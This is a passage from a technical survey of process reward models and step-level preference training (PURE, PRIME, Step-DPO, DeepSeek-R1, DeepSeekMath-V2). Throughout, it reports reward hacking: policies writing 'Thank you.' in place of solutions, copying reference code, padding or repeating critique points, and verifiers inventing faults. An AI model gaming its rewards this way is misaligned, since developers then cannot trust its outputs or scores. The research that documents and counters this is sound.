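A common objection to model labels is that models trained on them learn the judge's biases. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that models can favour an answer for its position, length or style. Their GPT-4 judge also seemed to underrate their own model on reasoning tasks, where human verdicts agreed more closely with an expert's check of the answers.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Zhong and colleagues prove that if the sources' errors are independent with the same average μ and variance σ², a weighted mixture still has average error μ, while its variance falls to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. With the weights 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, the variance falls by about half and the shared bias doesn't change. They also report that fusion halved the bias in practice, from 0.021 to 0.010, but they measured it against answers that GPT-4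 had picked, with GPT-4 as the judge, so the test can't detect GPT-4's own biases.

The errors of different models are not independent either. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. A perfect router between the two models would reach 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for people paired with either model.

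There is also good evidence for model labels. On 400 pairs, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict in 68.6% of cases. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used no human annotation. It scored each answer by how much more probable the answer was under a well-aligned model than under a less aligned one, and reached 82.6 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues found that gains on RewardBench above about 80 often don't carry over to other tests.

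Skywork's reward models are the best evidence that model labels needn't make style bias worse. In RM-Bench's hard setting, where style favours the worse answer, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 86.5% right, while none of the earlier reward models in the comparison exceeded 62.8%. It was trained mostly on pairs that no person had checked. But human-checked examples guided the labelling throughout, and the team didn't run the full process without them, so the result doesn't show that models could have done this on their own.

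## How local labels are used in training

A label on one step changes the policy only if training treats that step differently from the rest of the answer. In reinforcement learning, this depends on each token's advantage, a measure of how much better than usual the answer turned out from that token onward:

advantage at token t = sum of rewards from token t onward − baseline

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is often the average reward for other answers to the same prompt. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. If the only reward comes at the end, every token in an answer has the same advantage. Placing a score at the last token of each step, as in Wu and colleagues' formula, makes the advantage vary within the answer.

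Local labels can also provide a training signal when outcome rewards provide none. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem, so if every sampled answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to use process reward models, which can still distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

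### Adding up step scores

The standard formula sums the rewards for each step, which encourages padding. Ten steps that each score 0.9 total 9.0, while four such steps total 3.6, even when the two solutions are equally good. A policy can therefore raise its total by splitting one step into three or adding correct but unnecessary remarks.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that developers who use a PRM to choose among finished answers usually judge each answer by its worst step, yet reinforcement learning adds the steps up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and every later step receives zero. Suppose a PRM that gives negative scores to bad steps scores the ticket answer as follows:

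| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2. 25% of 36 is 9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3. 36 + 9 = 45 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. 50 − 45 = 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, the first two steps score so high that the whole answer scores well, and step 4 is rewarded for carrying the mistake forward. The minimum removes both problems, but it penalizes steps 1 and 2 as much as step 3. Other answers have to correct this. A correct solution that starts with the same two steps has a high minimum, so training on it makes those steps more likely again.

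PURE needs no new training algorithm. It replaces each score r(i) with

r*(i) = r(i) × exp(−r(i)/T) / sum over all steps j of exp(−r(j)/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. At T = 0.1, the value the team used, step 3 gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the sum is almost exactly the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. When they used the sum of the PRM's step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and the policy's average on five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. One nine-step answer began with three steps of planning. The PRM scored the planning highly and some of the solution steps badly, so the sum made planning more likely and solving less likely, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

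With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps and took about 30% as many steps as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Then, at step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had started to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Because the PRM scores text from left to right, it could not take into account that no solution would follow such a line.

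Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 53.3% for the PRM combined with answer checks, 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for answer checks alone, but the PRM's five listed scores average 48.3%, the same as for answer checks. The combination's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which it scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks it leads by about 0.6 points. The combination probably helps somewhat, since it also came first with two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect the late collapse of the PRM-only policy.

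Answer checks can also pass bad responses. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began writing long, repetitive answers that happened to end correctly. The checker passed them, the PRM had not been trained on such text, and the run collapsed within five updates.

### Rewarding progress

Another way to stop padding is to score the change each step makes. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines a step's reward as the chance of reaching a correct answer after the step minus the chance before it. In the earlier rollout example, the ticket answer's chances after its four steps were 1, 0.875, 0.375 and 0. Steps 2, 3 and 4 therefore get rewards of −0.125, −0.5 and −0.375, with the lowest going to step 3, the real mistake. A harmless extra remark leaves the chance unchanged and gets zero. Adding these rewards is safe because the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the final chance minus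 the initial one.

The chance of reaching a correct answer depends on which model completes the solution. *Rewarding Progress* uses a separate "prover" model for this instead of the policy being trained. A prover that always solves the problem, or never does, would show no progress at any step, so the method needs a prover of suitable strength. The researchers trained verifiers to predict progress, which avoids sampling continuations each time. Search with these verifiers was over 8% more accurate than search with outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. As with rollout labels, though, a mistake is not penalized if the prover silently corrects it.

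### Token rewards from outcome labels

PURE's process reward model (PRM) needs step labels, and a fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the PRM was trained on. Collecting new human labels at every stage of training would be far too expensive. Implicit process rewards avoid the need for step labels by extracting token scores from a model trained only on final results.

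The method starts from the reward in DPO. Take two language models, a reference π₀ and a copy φ, and define the reward of a whole answer as

r(y) = β log(φ(y) / π₀(y))

Training raises r for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, for example with a loss of −log σ(r(y)) for a right answer and −log σ(−r(y)) for a wrong one. No step label enters. But since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the reward splits into one term per token:

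r(y) = sum over tokens t of β log( φ(token t | earlier tokens) / π₀(token t | earlier tokens) )

Each term is the reward for its token. Suppose that after "36", φ gives the plus sign a probability of 0.1, while the reference gives it 0.5. With β = 0.05, the plus sign has a reward of 0.05 × log(0.1/0.5), or about −0.08. If φ gives the minus sign 0.85 and the reference gives it 0.45, the minus sign has a reward of about +0.03.

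Splitting a sum into terms doesn't by itself make the terms meaningful. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, supply the missing argument. Stop the answer after some prefix and let the reference model finish it in every possible way. Since exp(r(y)/β) is just φ(y)/π₀(y), its average over those endings is

φ(prefix)/π₀(prefix) × sum over endings of φ(ending | prefix)

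because the reference's probability for each ending cancels. The last sum is 1, as φ's probabilities for all endings must add up to one. Taking β times the logarithm of both sides gives

sum of token rewards so far = β log( average over endings of exp(r(y)/β) )

The running total is a kind of average of the final reward over all continuations, which a rollout would have to estimate by sampling. When β is very large, it approaches the ordinary average, which corresponds to a soft rollout label, and when β is very small, it approaches the highest final reward, which corresponds to a hard label.

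The identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the outcome model's score, but not that they locate mistakes. If φ has learned to recognise right answers by their tidy layout, the layout tokens will get the reward.

Yuan and colleagues trained such models on 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each, then used them to pick among sampled answers. The version trained with the DPO loss averaged 50.4% accuracy, against 47.8% for a PRM trained on rollout labels for the same data. A version trained on single right-or-wrong verdicts scored 48.4% and needed about one thirty-ninth of the computation. Adding rollout step labels in a second stage didn't help, as the average went from 50.4% to 50.1% by the scores listed. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since theirs were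 noisy. They also measured only how often the chosen answer was right, which is a poor test of step checking.

### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned these scores into a training method, PRIME. The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same language model, so every token reward is zero at first. Training then repeats four steps:

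1. The policy writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks the results.
2. The reward model trains on those answers and their results.
3. Each token earns its log-ratio reward. PRIME adds up the later token rewards, subtracts a baseline, and adds the answer's advantage from the result check.
4. The policy updates, and the next round begins.

After 240 training steps, a policy trained this way averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on results alone. It needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward.

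Updating the reward model throughout training mattered more than starting with an accurate one. A reward model pretrained on 500,000 extra examples and then kept fixed was accurate at first but became steadily worse as the policy changed. Updated reward models became more accurate over time. Even with updates, the pretrained model gave worse results than a plain copy of the policy's starting model, which suggests that closeness to the policy's own text matters more than extra data.

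PRIME needs a result that a program can check. Without one, the reward model has nothing to learn from.

### Pairs that differ at one step

DPO has no separate reward, so a local label has to affect training through the choice of pairs. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) takes a solution whose first error is known and adds the correct steps before the error to the prompt. The preferred text is a correct next step, and the rejected text is the original wrong step. For the ticket problem, the policy sees the question and steps 1 and 2, and "36 − 9 = 27" is preferred over "36 + 9 = 45".

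Steps shared by both solutions cancel in the DPO loss. Step-DPO also removes everything after the mistake, so training doesn't penalize the correct subtraction in step 4. Lai and colleagues report that training on 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 training steps improved models with over 70 billion parameters by almost 3 points on MATH. They also found that corrections sampled from the model itself worked better than those written by people or GPT-4, which the model would rarely produce.

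Local labels require a person or an automated method to find the error. *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids this search by generating rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step, so the error's position is known in advance. These deliberate errors may differ from the ones the policy makes most often.

*GPO* (2025) connects these pairs to reinforcement learning. Suppose both next steps come from the starting model, and the label prefers the one with the higher advantage A, meaning the better prospects compared with a typical next step. The paper proves that the best policy under step-level DPO is then also the solution to

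maximise the average of: sum over steps of log π(step | earlier steps) × exp(A(step)/β)

The policy imitates the starting model's own steps, giving more weight to better ones. With β = 0.5, a step with an advantage of +0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and a step with −0.5 counts 0.37 times as much. The result assumes the labels reflect true advantages, but no annotator or PRM provides these exactly.

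Step-DPO ignores every step except the one at the fork. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, instead train on whole solutions and give each step its own weight. In a rejected solution, the weight of step i is

exp(−γ r(i)) / sum over all steps j of exp(−γ r(j))

where r(i) is a PRM's score. In a preferred solution the minus signs disappear, so the best steps count most. If the ticket answer's steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.60 and γ is 5, step 3 takes 85% of the weight and step 4 takes 11%. Xu and colleagues report better results than both DPO and Step-DPO with four base models.

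### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected answer falls from −11 to −18, the gap grows from 1 to 6 and the loss decreases, although the policy is now less likely to give the answer people chose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may be worse than either of these two.

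When a small model, OLMo-1B, was trained on a single prompt with one-word answers to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. The training update pushes in the direction of the difference between the two words' internal vectors. Because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what makes "No" negative, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

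The same thing happened in safety training. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers, but for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. Write H(y) for the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes along answer y. Then

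CHES = H(A) · H(B) − H(A) · H(A)

for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and in tests on existing preference data a higher score went with a larger drop in the preferred answer's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the drop. Similar wording is therefore not the cause in itself. But "36 − 9 = 27" and "36 + 9 = 45" follow the same text and have nearly the same form, so a model is likely to represent them similarly too. Pairs that isolate an error precisely may be the riskiest ones to train on with plain DPO.

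The usual remedy adds a term that rewards the preferred answer's own probability:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(A)

A variant called DPOP applies a penalty only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the starting model. IPO, a common alternative to DPO, also depends only on the gap and showed the same displacement. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. This filtering suits Razin and colleagues' data, where pairs of similar answers carried little information. With step labels, it might discard the pairs that show where the error is, so the added term seems safer there.

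Displacement may also explain an odd result from Yuan and colleagues. The model they trained with DPO was their best judge of other models' solutions, but it solved only 25.8% of test problems, down from 45.2% before training. A version trained with KTO, which doesn't use pairs, solved 46.6% and was the worst judge. They didn't test whether displacement was the cause.

### Token methods without token labels

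Several methods apply DPO at the level of tokens while still learning from choices between whole answers. The best known, TDPO, comes from *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In ordinary DPO, the term Z cancels because both answers follow the same prompt. At the token level, each position has its own Z, which depends on all the text so far. *CHiP* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, explains that these terms no longer cancel once the two answers diverge. What is left over is a difference in drift. Write m(y) for the implied reward β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and K(y) for β times the KL divergence of the policy's next-token probabilities from the starting model's, added up along answer y. Then

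loss = −log σ( m(A) − m(B) − α × [K(B) − K(A)] )

In the default version, training can't change K(A) through this term, so the term mainly keeps the policy close to its starting point along the rejected answer. It controls how far the policy drifts at each token but contains no information about which tokens were good. *TGDPO* (2025) found that TDPO's benchmark scores were very close to DPO's, and states that TDPO, unlike its own method, lacks a token-level reward.

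TGDPO takes its token rewards from a model already trained on preferences, using the same log-ratio as PRIME. The choice of that model greatly affects the results. With one base model, TGDPO scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 using token rewards from a DPO-trained model and 26.9% using rewards from a SimPO-trained one, compared with 11.0% for TDPO. The preference labels were judgements of whole answers, so the difference lies in how well each model had inferred token rewards from them.

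TIS-DPO estimates a weight for each token using two models, one steered towards good answers and the other towards bad ones. If the first model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.2, the token is treated as important to a good answer. If the models differ mainly in style, the weights will favour stylistic tokens. Song groups TIS-DPO with methods that reweight answers from other sources to suit the policy being trained.

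Segment-level reward models score units of text between a token and a sentence in length. One design cuts the text wherever the model's next-token prediction becomes uncertain, scores each segment, and averages the scores to predict which answer people preferred. The denser rewards are easier to learn from than a single score at the end, and a segment is more likely than a token to express a complete idea. But scores of 0.8 and −0.2 for an answer's two segments give the same average as 0.3 and 0.3, so a preference for that answer doesn't determine which pair of scores is right. The reward model can learn the difference only if one of the segments, or a similar one, appears in other answers.

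### Labels and training signals of different sizes

PURE and Step-DPO start from labels on steps, so their labels already match the unit they train on. The other methods start from a label on the whole answer. TDPO leaves the missing detail out, and the rest have to guess it:

| Method | Label | Unit of training | Source of the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Human step labels | Step | None needed |
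| Step-DPO | First error and a correction | Step | None needed |
| Full-Step-DPO | Right or wrong answer | Step | A PRM trained with the final verdict copied to every step |
| PRIME | Right or wrong answer | Token | Patterns that separate right from wrong answers |
| TDPO | Preferred answer | Token | Nothing supplies it |
| TIS-DPO | Preferred answer | Token | Two contrasting models |
| Segment rewards | Preferred answer | Segment | Similar segments in other answers |

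Step labels guessed from the final verdict can be good when there are many answers to compare. Bao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the method of guessing matters, since copying the verdict to every step produced a far weaker process reward model (PRM) than dividing the credit among the steps. Full-Step-DPO also copies the verdict, but its training set has 32 solutions per problem, so some of the errors average out.

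Developers also lose information when they average detailed labels. A solution with nineteen steps scored 0.98 and one scored 0.10 averages 0.94, which is higher than the average for a flawless solution whose twenty steps all score 0.93. Full-Step-DPO uses this average to choose which solutions to pair, although it requires the preferred one to have the right answer. UltraFeedback averages over four qualities, so an answer that is truthful but unhelpful can tie with one that is mediocre at both.

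A developer can avoid both losses by letting each label apply to the part it describes. Gan and colleagues do this for a mixture of human step labels and much cheaper outcome labels. Their PRM predicts two numbers for each step, the probability that it breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs faulty reasoning. If p(t) is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

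p(t) = p(t−1) × (1 − break) + (1 − p(t−1)) × repair

Step labels train p(t) at the steps that have them, while outcome labels train only the last value, which depends on all the earlier ones. In the longer ticket answer, which corrects itself at step 5, suppose p is 0.95 after step 2. If step 3 has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0, p falls to 0.19. If step 4 changes nothing and step 5 has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, p rises to 0.91.

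The team took its step labels from a fifth of PRM800K. These labels stop at the first error, so nearly everything the PRM learns about repairs must come from the outcome labels. On average, the team's PRM beat the Qwen team's by 5.6% in guiding search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. The two PRMs have different base models, so the gains don't come only from combining the labels.

### Agents and retrieval

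According to Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models*, developers now apply PRMs to code, robotics and agents as well as mathematics. For an agent, a step is an action such as a search or a click, which at least makes its boundaries clear. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the log-ratio reward to this setting. It compares two complete runs at the same task, trains a reward model with a DPO-style loss to favour the better run, and gives each action the reward

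β log( φ(action | history) / π_old(action | history) )

where π_old is the policy's own most recent version. Because it learns from comparisons, it can use runs that differ in quality as well as ones that simply succeed or fail. But it still has to work out from whole runs which action mattered.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a method that intervenes on individual steps of a failed run to find the one that caused the failure. It then checks a corrected version of that step and pairs it with the original for preference training. This produces the kind of pair Step-DPO uses without a human label, but the developer must be able to rerun the task from the middle, which is easy in a simulated shop but not after an agent has sent a real email.

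PRO-Step, the 2026 system for questions that take several searches, builds its pairs from a tree. At each point, the policy tries several next steps, and a PRM trained on a model judge's labels marks each as sound or flawed. A step's value combines this mark with the quality of the answers its branch leads to. If two steps from the same point differ enough in value, they become a pair with the same history. The loss skips the retrieved documents because the policy didn't write them.

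Trained on 5,000 questions, the policy averaged an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 44.1 across five question sets. Search-R1, trained only on final answers with about 170,000 examples, averaged 40.7. About two thirds of this gain comes from judging the steps, since the average fell to 41.9 when Kim and colleagues removed the PRM and valued steps only by the answers they led to. Changing the loss lowered the average more, to 39.1 when they replaced DPO with imitation of good steps and to 36.6 when they replaced it with KTO.

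## When finer labels beat a check of the final answer

PRO-Step's policy learned more from judged steps than from final answers alone. But a program can often check final answers in any quantity at almost no cost, so step labels are worth collecting only if they supply something that many such checks can't. Theory suggests they do so less often than one might expect. In practice, their value depends mostly on whether a program can check the answer at all.

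### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from the reward for each step of a task with learning from only the total reward for the same attempts. They prove that when each attempt has H steps, learning from totals multiplies the data needed by at most a factor that grows as a power of H.

A small example shows how totals can reveal the value of steps. Suppose a task has two steps with two options each, and the attempts earn these totals:

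| | Then C | Then D |
|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Nobody scored a step, but C adds 0.4 more than D whichever option came first, and A adds 0.3 more than B. The general method is least squares, which picks the step-reward function r̂ that minimises

sum over attempts of (r̂(step 1) + … + r̂(step H) − total)²

Jia and colleagues fit r̂ on half of the data and use it to fill in step rewards for the other half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then train on the result.

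Errors in r̂ can cancel. If r̂ overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates the next by 0.3, the total is right even though both steps are wrong. A new policy that took only the overrated step would then look better than it is. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situations. What happens after such a situation doesn't depend on how the attempt reached it, so varying errors before it can't reliably cancel errors after it, and the errors show up in the totals.

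The result is a limit on how badly r̂ can misjudge a new policy π:

|value of π under r̂ − true value of π| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, over all steps in all situations, of how often π takes that step in that situation to how often the data contain it.

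For example, suppose a row of 20 rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. The data come from a policy that picks doors at random, while π always takes the better door. π therefore takes each better door twice as often as the data policy does, so C is 2. A cruder analysis that compared whole routes would involve a factor of about a million, because the data policy follows π's route in only one of about a million attempts. The theorem replaces that factor with H³ × C, or 16,000. With 40 rooms, it replaces a trillion with 128,000.

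The result extends to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the bound grows by a factor of V × exp(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. That factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 1,200 when V is 3. It is hard to infer the size of a reward gap from near-certain choices, which is also why response times can help.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that a fixed policy collected the data in advance, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover the steps the new policy will take. The basic version needs this coverage for every policy that training might produce. A more cautious version fits a separate reward function for each policy and needs coverage only for the best policy.

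Coverage is the assumption that is hard to meet for language models. A room is the same however someone reached it, but a language model's situation at each token is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again. C then becomes the ratio for whole answers, which is a million in the example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this change in C when they apply their result to DPO.

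This makes the theorem uninformative, because both kinds of data could need impractically many examples. It doesn't favour step labels, since comparable bounds for them contain the same ratio. The power of H also allows a large practical difference, as H³ is already 8,000 for 20 steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from weak algorithms. That is a reasonable hypothesis for language models, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

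The setup also treats the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, so a step matters only through what it adds to the final score. A false step that leads to the right answer receives no penalty. A developer who wants valid reasoning has a different goal, which right-or-wrong labels on final answers can't define, however many there are.

### Rollouts as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also study step rewards from sampled continuations. As in *Rewarding Progress*, a step's advantage is the change it makes in the expected result of μ, the policy that samples the continuations. They prove that, for any μ, the policy with the highest expected sum of advantages also has the highest true result, because the expected sum equals the policy's value minus μ's value, which is constant.

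Adding up the raw expected results can select the wrong policy. Suppose an answer that opens with X is worth 0.6 whatever comes next. An answer that opens with Y can be worth 1, but μ always finishes it badly and gets 0. On its own, μ opens with X.

| Path | Sum of expected results | Sum of advantages | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then any ending | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
| Y, then the good ending | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 1 |

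This supports the method in *Rewarding Progress* over using raw rollout labels as rewards. But the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it, so the choice of completer still matters.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models while developing its R1 reasoning model and abandoned them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give three reasons:

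- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The policy learns to exploit the process reward model. Retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the whole procedure.

They grant that these models rank finished answers well and can help guide a search. They describe the failure in a single paragraph, without measurements, and say it doesn't show that the approach can't work.

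Other teams have documented the exploitation in more detail. PURE's policy learned to write "Thank you." instead of a solution. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the human critique's points the model covered, the model wrote far too many points. When the reward also penalised extra points, the model eventually began repeating the same point. The process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

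Policies exploit outcome checks too. In *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing fast code for graphics processors, early models copied the reference program they were meant to improve. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used the reference library's functions. A developer can read a rule-based check, find the loophole and close it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's scores.

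DeepSeek used only such rules to train R1-Zero, the first version of R1. A program checked whether each final answer was right and whether the text followed the required format. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The program checked about 5.3 million answers (10,400 updates with 512 answers each), compared with 75,000 labelled solutions in PRM800K. Even if a model learns more from each solution with step labels, this matters much less when outcome labels are free and nearly unlimited.

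R1-Zero shows that large gains are possible without step labels. Step labels might still have added to those gains, but the paper reports no matching run with a process reward. The starting model also mattered. Guo and colleagues say their early attempts with two much smaller models didn't meaningfully improve results on AIME, because those models became repetitive as their answers grew longer.

Checking answers also missed qualities users wanted. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1, the team rewarded the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. The team also trained reward models on 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged for helpfulness, and on 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer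 training on them risked reward hacking.

### The same solutions with both kinds of label

Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, offer a more direct comparison, because they trained on the same solutions with either answer labels or step labels. Their method estimates the probability that each token belongs to correct reasoning. In one variant, PIPA-M, this is

F(t) = π(t) × g(t) / π₀(t)

where π(t) is the policy's probability for token t, π₀(t) is the starting model's, and g(t) is a learned estimate, made before the token appears, that the step will be correct. Training raises F for tokens labelled correct and lowers it for the rest. An answer label marks every token of the ticket answer as incorrect, while step labels mark steps 1 and 2 as correct. The other variant, PIPA-N, differs mainly in assuming that the starting model's text resembles wrong answers in particular.

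The step labels came from a tree search, which scored each step from −1 to 1 by how promising it was. Every step in a right answer counted as correct, as did any step in a wrong answer that scored at least 0.5. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing answer labels with step labels. The two base models are 7-billion-parameter mathematics models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

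| Method and data | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA-M, pairs | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| PIPA-N, pairs | −1.6 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| PIPA-M, single answers | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| PIPA-N, single answers | −1.0 | −1.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| KTO, pairs | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| KTO, single answers | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| DPO, pairs | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +0.6 |

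With the two PIPA variants, step labels raised accuracy in all eight comparisons on MATH, by 0.9 points on average, but lowered it in five of eight on the easier GSM8K. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the consistent gains on MATH are some evidence of a real benefit. With KTO, step labels lowered MATH accuracy in two of four comparisons. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of label. For example, with the DeepSeek model, paired data and answer labels, PIPA-N beat KTO on MATH by 4.9 points.

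Wang and colleagues conclude that step labels are more useful for hard reasoning and may be unnecessary or harmful for simple tasks. Label noise could explain part of this, since labels based on how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer tend to miss mistakes on easy problems. People didn't label these steps, so the experiment can't show whether accurate labels would also have hurt performance on GSM8K.

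The one clear effect of step labels on DPO was that training made correct solutions more probable. Training with answer labels made them less probable, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues suggest that answer labels also penalise the sound steps that wrong solutions share with correct ones. The increase with step labels is a reason to worry less about training on pairs that isolate an error, though accuracy barely changed.

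### Proofs

A final-answer reward can favour a solution that isn't really a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that this is why models sometimes guess an answer to a science problem and then confirm that it fits. Under such a reward, guessing is always at least as good as giving up, and a lucky search gets the same reward as a derivation. The researchers call this explanation a conjecture because nobody has yet run the training experiment that would test it.

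With proofs, there is usually no final answer to match, and DeepSeek itself returned to human judgement there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The team then trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and gives its own score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier earns

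1 − |s′ − s|

provided it follows the required format. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. It is the usual weakness of an outcome label, with the verifier's criticism now in the place of the solution.

The experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, judging whether the faults it reported were real and justified its score. The team trained a second verifier on these judgements and multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's rating. The second verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise may overstate the improvement, because the first verifier was trained to raise that rating.

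The policy learns to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the policy still earns up to 0.24 for admitting the faults, but nothing for claiming that the proof is complete. If the proof scores 0.5, the policy earns up to 0.62 for assessing it honestly and at most 0.50 for claiming that it is perfect. The policy therefore does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

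As the proofs grew harder to judge, the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the second verifier votes on whether the reported faults are real. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The team sends unclear cases to experts or drops them from the dataset. In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no agreement rate.

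The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. Each problem could take a lot of computation, with 64 initial proofs, 64 analyses of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

These results are good evidence in favor of judging the reasoning when there is no final answer to check. They are weaker evidence for step labels, because the experts scored whole proofs and whole analyses rather than individual steps. The published results also don't isolate how much the second verifier improved the proofs.

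### Successors and undisclosed methods

In *QED-Nano*, a smaller project that also uses no step rewards, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, applied the schemes. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. It also limits a proof with a particular omission to 5 points.

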